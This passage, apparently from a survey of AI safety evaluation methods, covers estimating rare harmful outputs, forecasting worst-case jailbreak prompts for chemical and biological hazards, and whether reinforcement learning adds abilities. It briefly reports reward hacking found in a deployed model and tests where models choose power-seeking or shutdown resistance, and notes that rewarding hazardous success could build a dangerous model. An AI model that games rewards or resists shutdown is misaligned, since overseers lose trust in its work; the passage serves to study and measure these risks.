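Suppose the evaluator instead tests the same model on each step separately, starting from a correct solution to the previous steps. Twenty attempts at each step, 200 in all, have a 99% chance of showing at least one success at every step. A user who can recognise a correct step and retry a wrong one needs on average about 33 single-step attempts to complete the task, compared with about 170,000 full runs for a user who can only judge the final result. Failed full runs therefore do little to rule out that the model could help someone with some expertise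 and patience.

Multiplying the rates for separate steps can mislead in the other direction. The product is correct only if success at each step is independent of success at the others. A model that does every step correctly in 30% of runs and fails every step in the rest also has a 30% success rate on each step, but it completes the task in 30% of runs instead of six in a million. The evaluator needs some complete runs to tell these cases apart. Steps in a real task may also be hard to check until the end, and a mistake that nobody notices can't be retried.

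### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

Most evaluators can't draw three million samples per prompt, and even that many failures would give only an upper bound on the output's probability. Several groups have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a very rare output without first observing one.

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, using language models small enough to check the estimates. The models had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were tokens drawn independently at random, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and picked tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then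 limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

One family of methods was importance sampling. Let P be the original distribution of inputs and Q another one, in which the rare event happens more often. The tester samples from Q and corrects for the change:

Pr(event) = average over Q of [P(x)/Q(x) · 1(event happens on x)]

The last factor is 1 if input x causes the event and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a set of inputs causes the event and has a total probability of one in a million under P. The tester samples from a distribution Q in which these inputs come up one time in ten, and gives each hit a weight of 1/100,000. A thousand samples yield about 100 hits, and the weighted average is about one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of inputs to produce a few hits. The main task is finding a good Q, which Wu and Hilton did by searching for inputs that raise the model's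 score for the target token.

The other family of methods is meant to avoid the search. In the more successful version, the tester records the model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Every first part can then be combined with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into more than four billion synthetic ones. In a simpler version, the tester fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top score.

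Importance sampling performed best, followed by the recombination method. The bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same well-chosen number. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't search for inputs. They describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the hashes behave like random numbers.

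This example shows a weakness of importance sampling for safety work. If the search finds no input that triggers the event, the estimate is zero, which reflects the failure of the search. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such zeros were common for the rarest tokens in the same small models. They also criticised the 2024 study's scoring method. Its scoring rule was undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in a real evaluation.

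Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each passed by one in ten of the cases that reach it. At each stage, the method keeps the cases of internal activity that come closest to triggering the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. The final estimate is the product of the pass rates.

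When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method beat the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The heavier penalty is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to rule out a hazard, since an underestimate would support a false assurance.

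*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain idea to large commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only their answers. It estimates how often a model produces an extremely long response, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. Length suits the method because it increases gradually, so each step can aim for a slightly longer answer. A hazard test scored only as pass or fail has no intermediate levels, but a multi-step task could supply them if the evaluator gave credit for each completed step.

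The prompts in that experiment came from an artificial distribution based on how another model represents its vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict from the test prompts how dangerous the worst user prompt would be. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

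They began by measuring the elicitation probability of each test prompt. In most cases, they wrote down one specific harmful answer and read off the probability that the model gives to each token in it, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. This method requires no sampling, takes a single pass through the model, and works as well for a probability of one in a trillion as for one in two.

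Next they converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. Because a is negative, the forecast rises with n. Inverting the definition of the score converts the forecast score back into a probability.

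On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line puts the best prompt in 100 at a probability of one in a million and the best in 1,000 at one in 10,000. That factor is then 1.5, so the forecast is about one in 460 for the best prompt in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the best in 100,000. Researchers can therefore forecast that a larger set will contain a prompt that works quite often, even if every prompt they tested works very rarely.

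The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy for expecting the Gumbel shape, and rely on experiments to show that it fits.

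In the main experiments, the target answers contained dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. For each subject, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts that asked for the information without giving it away. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts as the test set to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made log-normal forecasts, which fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

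They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the later prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They used the probability of a single key word in the answer as the elicitation probability for this quantity. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one prompt yields the target answer when the model responds once to each. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

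| Quantity | Average error of the tail fit | Average error of the log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. This difference matters more to a developer than the average error, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. With 900 test prompts and a target of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

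The average error was 1.7 powers of ten even though 72% of forecasts were within one power of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by about 3.5 powers of ten or more on average, a factor of over 3,000. The method is therefore better at showing that a risk grows with scale than at certifying that one particular risk is below a limit. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a tail fit to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test set. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, but cut the log-normal forecast's error by only 0.08.

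Their results for aggregate risk are relevant to the bound for pooled samples. The total risk could be high even though no single prompt had a high elicitation probability, because many small chances add up, and an adversary with enough attempts would get the information.

The method also worked for behaviors other than misuse. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts (standing instructions from the company that deploys the model) and multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or resist shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecasts.

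The misuse results combine the two Claude models and the two base models, so they do not show whether forecasts are as good for base models alone. The method applies to base models without changes, because they assign token probabilities in the same way.

### Whether later prompts resemble the test set

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by generating one large pool of prompts for each subject and dividing it. They did not test adversaries who adapt their prompts to the model's responses.

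Even a shared distribution may not be enough. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the test set must also contain the kinds of prompt that score highest in use. In their example, one type of prompt occurs once in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of that type, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. The fitted line would miss these completely, even though it described all the other prompts well.

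They then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the result on 2,050 other prompts from the same set.

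This seems to conflict with the 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. The results probably differ because each of their prompt pools came from one model following one set of instructions, so the prompts resembled each other more than real users' prompts do. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that with uniform prompts, the usual way of fitting the line tends to make forecasts slightly too high, unless a heavy tail or a rare type of prompt lowers them. The WildChat result is more relevant to hazardous capabilities, where a few experts may ask very different questions from everyone else.

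Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its tail becomes easy to forecast. In a test where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the improved forecast applies to the fine-tuned model and gives no assurance about the base model, which an attacker could fine-tune differently.

A developer can also take test prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. They counted misbehaviour in 20 categories and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT after release. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.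 For GPT-5.4, though, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task as intended). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Changes in prompts between releases mattered less.

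Even with realistic prompts, sample size limits what a developer can detect. The study set its threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. By the zero-success bound, a developer needs about 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a misbehaviour that rare at least once. The conversations also left out business accounts, files and API use. More importantly for hazards, a company's chat logs don't include anyone who runs stolen or published weights on their own machines.

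### Whether the evaluator can name the answer

Reading token probabilities requires the evaluator to write down the answer in advance. This is feasible for a known fact, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. The probability of one wording leaves out all the others, so it underestimates the chance that a user gets the information. The evaluator has no sentence to score when the answer is a long plan or a solution they don't know.

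Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters by sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether a key word appeared anywhere. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten for the worst prompt. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above it later, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases. But this method requires the repeated sampling that token probabilities had avoided, and a key word can appear in an answer that is wrong or useless.

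Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with a judge model in place of the named answer. They steered a copy of the tested model towards harmful answers by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. They then sampled from this copy, used the judge to identify harmful answers, and weighted each one by its probability in the original model relative to the copy. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a judge, but its method moves step by step towards the rare outputs, and its experiments concern the readability of children's stories.

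The evidence for the steering method is strongest for moderately rare events. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and excluded requests for which none of those samples was harmful. The Phi-4 estimate of five in a trillion is far below anything this check can confirm. The estimate will also usually miss any kind of harmful answer that the original model occasionally writes but the unsafe copy almost never does.

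They also used their estimates to predict the worst request in a larger set, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy, because they divided 7,725 rewritten requests at random into a test set and a deployment set. The test set therefore contained several rewordings of nearly every deployment request.

A judge removes the need for exact wording, but it still has to recognise a dangerous answer. It may miss one if the tested model knows more about the subject than the judge or the people who wrote the judge's instructions.

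When the evaluator knows the answer, it helps to score some wrong answers too. A model that can't tell which of 50 answers is correct may still give the correct one a probability of 2% by guessing. In contrast, a fine-tuned model might give the correct answer a probability of one in a million and each of several equally plausible wrong answers one in a billion. All of 1,000 samples would almost certainly fail, but the correct answer is still 1,000 times as likely as each wrong one, which is good evidence that the model has the knowledge. If fine-tuning penalised correct and incorrect answers equally, the ideal solution from the previous section implies that the ratio was the same in the base model.

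## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or amplifies existing ones

Inferring what a base model knows from its fine-tuned version assumes that training only changes the probability of answers the base model could already give. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes existing solutions more frequent or can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

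A language model assigns every text a nonzero probability, so the disagreement is about solutions too rare to find in a feasible number of samples. Researchers therefore compare models by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, with k in the hundreds.

### Evidence for amplification

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and questions about images. The maths comparison used true base models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Another group had applied reinforcement learning to these models without supervised fine-tuning first, and rewarded only correct final answers.

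The six maths benchmarks ranged from the school-level problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students. Yue and colleagues drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the benchmark, and allowed each answer up to 16,384 tokens. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which made up the last 5% of the probability at each position. Both settings favour likely answers, so the results may understate what the full distribution contains. The base and trained versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples. This probably handicapped the base models, which often replied with badly formatted text or nonsense.

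With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained versions did better, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-trained models known for strong AIME results. These models scored up to nearly 30 points higher than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models still overtook them when given more attempts.

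The lists of solved problems also suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, using competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. On problems held out from training, the results were:

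| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage, the share of problems solved within many attempts, fell by about 5 points while single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, however, coverage rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps and ended at 95.4%. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 with 256 attempts per problem. This experiment is better evidence for "little or no expansion" than for a general rule that RLVR shrinks coverage.

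Less varied output explains only part of the loss of coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage rose but remained below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty during training left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Increasing the number of answers per prompt during training from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model.

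### Lucky guesses and easy problems

When k is high, a model is more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. One correct final answer among that many attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model solved the problem.

To check whether correct answers were guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them for the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of these at a rate below 5%. One case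 was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a valid chain, compared with four of six for the RL-trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's coverage, although the AIME check rests on very few problems.

A lucky guess is less likely to succeed in coding, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The curves crossed there too, but neither starting model was a base model, since one had already been instruction-tuned and the other was distilled. In a published excerpt of the results on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the RL-trained model solved.

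Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could predict the RL-trained model's solutions about as well as it could predict the more typical of its own. They tested only two AIME problems, and their measure averages over all the tokens in a solution. RLVR can produce most of its gain by changing fewer than 4% of tokens, so a solution could look typical on average and still depend on a few choices that the base model rarely makes.

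In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics, got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved 60% of the problems within four attempts, 91% within 16, and all 29 within 64.

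This is clean evidence of amplification, but only for easy cases. The base model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5% per attempt, so training made common answers reliable and did not find anything close to a one-in-a-million solution. The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, but by the same 95% bound that applies to a run of failed samples, it could still fail to solve up to about 10% of similar problems in that many attempts.

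Some of the apparent gain from RLVR comes from learning to format answers rather than from better problem solving. Du and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to put its final answer inside a set wrapper. A short training run raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly wrapped from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of the wrapper rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A longer run of 2,000 further steps raised accuracy regardless of the wrapper from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that sustained training also improved the model's mathematical ability. An evaluator who counts badly formatted answers as failures could mistake better formatting for a new ability.

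A few worked examples in the prompt can produce some of the same gains as reinforcement learning without changing the weights. In one comparison by Du and colleagues, such examples raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% of the RL-trained version. On MATH-500, they raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the 61.4% after reinforcement learning. Either the examples didn't bring out all of the base model's ability, or training had added some.

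Distillation, unlike RLVR, clearly expanded the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on long solutions written by its much stronger R1 model. The distilled version solved far more problems than the base model at every number of attempts (k) they tested. They conclude that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. Even if RLVR only amplifies existing abilities, a developer can't assume that all post-training does.

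### Learning from problems with no successes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The model samples a group of G answers, each with a reward rᵢ of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then gives each answer a weight:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group + ε)

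ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers that of answers with negative weights. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt's rewards.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is

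1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If the model generates 16 answers per group, the chance that at least one is correct is about 81% for a problem it solves one time in ten, 1.6% for one time in a thousand, and 0.0016% for one time in a million. Ordinary RLVR therefore has little chance of learning solutions that the model almost never produces at the start. Experiments that report new abilities have used longer training, partial credit or outside examples to overcome this.

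*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged training in ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) expanded what a model could solve in letter-based two-dimensional puzzles on which the base model did poorly. But the base model may already have solved some of these puzzles, in which case training could have amplified an existing ability. Sun and colleagues object that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to isolate how a new strategy arose.

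Sun and colleagues control for this in their own experiment by using a single family of artificial problems. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the family they studied most closely, the model has to write a program that accepts any tape containing a given colour pattern. They invented the programming syntax and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have memorised solutions from the internet.

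The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0% at pass@128 on 100 test problems. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed, which gave it credit for partly correct programs. This alone almost never produced a full solution. But after they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. The model ended at 100% on the test problems, which were separate from the 742 it had trained on.

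This is the strongest of these results against pure amplification, because no teacher supplied solutions and the gain carried over to new problems. However, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so its score of zero does not show what its base model could do. The score also does not rule out rare solutions. If Sun and colleagues drew 128 attempts for each of the 100 problems, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate is about 0.023%. At their default of 768 attempts per training step, the 450 steps before the jump would have involved about 346,000 attempts, so training could have found many correct solutions even at a success rate below that bound.

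The recipe failed on a harder *Manufactoria* family, where the warm-up raised the partial score a little but the model never solved a problem in full. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with training on easier families. The model mastered the target problems after a sequence that ended with a family about matching patterns, but failed after one that ended with a similarly difficult family about comparing numbers. One unsuccessful training run is therefore weak evidence that no other run would succeed.

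In a further experiment, the researchers trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The training problems covered separate skills, such as handling gravity or a moving container. On several tests that combined two skills, the model's success rate rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. It stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

The curriculum study by Cai and colleagues relied on outside examples. At the start of each of three rounds, the researchers had the model attempt every training problem 256 times, and repeated this three times, to find the problems it could barely solve or not solve at all. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions. Finally, they applied GRPO to a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

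Training with the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three maths benchmarks, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed to solve a total of 538 test problems within 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that they had previously solved.

At least three of the five starting models were not base models, because they had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation. Qwen2.5-7B, which clearly was a base model, improved from 40.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 45.6% on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, and random guessing would get an AIME problem right within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

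The main difficulty is that every round included solutions from a teacher, so the comparison with ordinary RLVR does not separate their effect from that of the curriculum or the reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can expand coverage. The study therefore doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can add abilities by itself. This hardly matters for someone who holds a base model's weights, because Qwen2.5-7B received only 80 teacher solutions over the three rounds, and anyone with access to a stronger model could obtain that many.

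Ordinary RLVR also sometimes did better than its average suggests. It raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, it cut the score from 73.6% to 55.4%. The effect on coverage evidently depends a good deal on the starting model.

### Effective support and component skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or amplifies existing ones depends on what the base model can already do. Qu uses two measures of this. Effective support is whether the model produces complete, successful solutions often enough for someone to find one within a feasible number of samples. Mastery of component skills is whether the model can carry out each step when given the correct starting point and told which operation to perform. Qu scores mastery by the model's least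 reliable step, since one missing skill can ruin a solution.

These two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Findable | Present | Success in one attempt rises, with little change at large k |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or never seen | Present | The model can learn to combine its skills, if training ever produces a success to reward |
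| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or never seen | At least one missing or unreliable | Little, until other training supplies the missing skill |

If a model appears to solve whole problems but fails the component tests, Qu treats the tests as suspect. The model may be using a different method or a memorised answer.

On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied the amplification regime. Qu places a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in the composition-limited regime. Yuan and colleagues taught models the functions f and g separately, without showing them f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning could then teach the models the combination, and what they learned transferred to new settings. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to base models partway through pretraining. That improved both single-attempt accuracy and success at large k. When supervised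 fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly concentrated the model's output on fewer answers. A model's coverage after RLVR may therefore depend on the training that came before as well as on RLVR itself.

Qu tested the framework on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds.

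Qu gave copies of each model different amounts of supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. Only a fully correct sequence earned a reward. The test drew 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
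|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After separate training on both operations, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, yet none solved any combined problems in 9,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning left the two Qwen models at zero but raised Gemma to 47.6%. Gemma improved because it could already solve a few of the training problems. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, a test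 of 9,600 attempts would produce no successes about 64% of the time. The small initial test had therefore missed solutions that occurred often enough for training to amplify.

With 100 combined examples, the Qwen models began to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning then raised both their single-attempt accuracy and their pass@64. The gain in pass@64 goes beyond the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe, in which gains shrink or disappear at large k. But the models still had to produce some correct solutions before reinforcement learning could help. The experiments fit the view that RLVR amplifies rare solutions so strongly that the result looks like a new ability on any practical test.

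The evidence that component skills are a separate predictor is weaker. Models that saw the addition operation only inside 300 combined examples scored 0% or 1% when Qu tested that operation alone, although they used it successfully in complete solutions. A component test can therefore miss a skill that the model has in another context. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that component scores predict anything beyond what effective support predicts. A real task is also much harder to divide into steps than a sequence of two known operations.

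### Consequences for the inference

If RLVR only amplifies existing abilities, then a model that reliably performs a hazardous task after RLVR shows that the starting model already succeeded at the task often enough for the successes to be found. Failure after RLVR, however, does not show that the starting model lacked the ability. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved four problems that the RL-trained version did not. A developer who tested only the trained version on those four would have wrongly concluded that the base model could not solve them.

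The base model's wider coverage has little practical value to someone who can't recognise the one correct answer among 1,024. But anyone who can check answers automatically can also use that check as a reward to train the model to answer correctly more often.

If training can also combine existing skills into new abilities, then even a perfect test of the base model can't establish the limits of what models trained from it can do. A developer who knew the exact probability of every output from Qu's two Qwen models after they were trained on each operation separately could correctly report that combined solutions were too rare to find. Yet 100 examples and a short run of reinforcement learning would raise the models' success rates to 31% and 45%.

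All these experiments rewarded success at mathematics, code or puzzles, whereas safety training usually penalises competent hazardous answers. The gaps of 5 and 9 points in the maths results were a side effect of training that wasn't meant to suppress those solutions, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much capability goes undetected after refusal training.

Someone who wanted to build a dangerous model would instead reward success at hazardous tasks, which makes the maths and code results more relevant. How far they apply depends on whether success can be checked cheaply and automatically. Software can often check whether an attack on a test computer worked, so a training run can score hundreds of thousands of attempts. For many biological tasks, the only reliable check is a laboratory experiment, which is far too slow and expensive to repeat that often.

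## Testing the base model directly

If developers test the base model itself, they do not need to estimate how much post-training lowered the probability of an answer. But most tests are designed for assistants, and a base model can fail them for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

### How a base model fails an assistant's test

A base model may respond to a question by adding more questions. Even if it answers, it may then invent and solve a second problem, in which case a program that grades the last number in the response will grade the wrong one. Tasks with tools add further ways to fail, because an agent scaffold requires every turn to contain a command in a fixed format.

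An evaluator can count missing answers to check how much they lower a model's score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen base models on AIME problems and found no final answer in 12.2% of the responses. If a model with that rate of missing answers scored 10% overall, and its missing answers would have been right as often as the ones it gave, completing every response would raise its score only to about 11%.

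Format can also affect the reasoning itself. Zhang and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin each response with "Alright", the usual first word of its RL-trained version. With no other change, its success rate on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 19.3%, so adding one word achieved about a third of that gain. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model's ordinary score had understated what it could do. But the researchers knew which word to try only because they had the RL-trained model's responses.

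### Worked examples and probability scoring

The simplest way to get answers in the right format is to put a few solved problems before the real one, so that the most natural continuation is another solution in the same form. In Du and colleagues' experiments, such examples nearly doubled a small base model's score on school-level maths. For a hazard evaluation, the examples have to show the form of an answer without giving away its content, so they should come from harmless tasks with a similar structure.

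A prompt of a few kilobytes may leave much of a base model's ability unused because it carries too little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two small open models by the length of the program needed to reach a given score. The base models could reach strong scores in mathematics, translation and instruction following, but their best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, mainly training data or changed weights. The post-trained models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. These lengths are only upper limits, though, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program and a better prompt may exist.

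Another remedy is to use multiple-choice questions. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. Because the model doesn't generate any text, it can't lose marks for bad formatting or for failing to stop.

Evaluators need to correct for the length of the answer options, because every extra token lowers an option's total probability. A three-token option with a probability of 50% per token has a total probability of 12.5%. A ten-token option with 70% per token has a total of only 2.8%, although each token is more predictable. Evaluators can instead compare the average log-probability per token, or label the options and compare only the probabilities of the labels.

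Probability scoring tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one. A model can also get answers right by guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 30 would not be unusual. The method is most useful for testing factual knowledge, and it can't show whether a model could carry out a plan.

### Getting better answers by changing the sampling

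Over a long solution, ordinary sampling will pick some unlikely tokens, and one bad choice can ruin the rest. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a better way of sampling could match reinforcement learning with no change to the weights. They aimed to sample from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

p_α(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Z(x)

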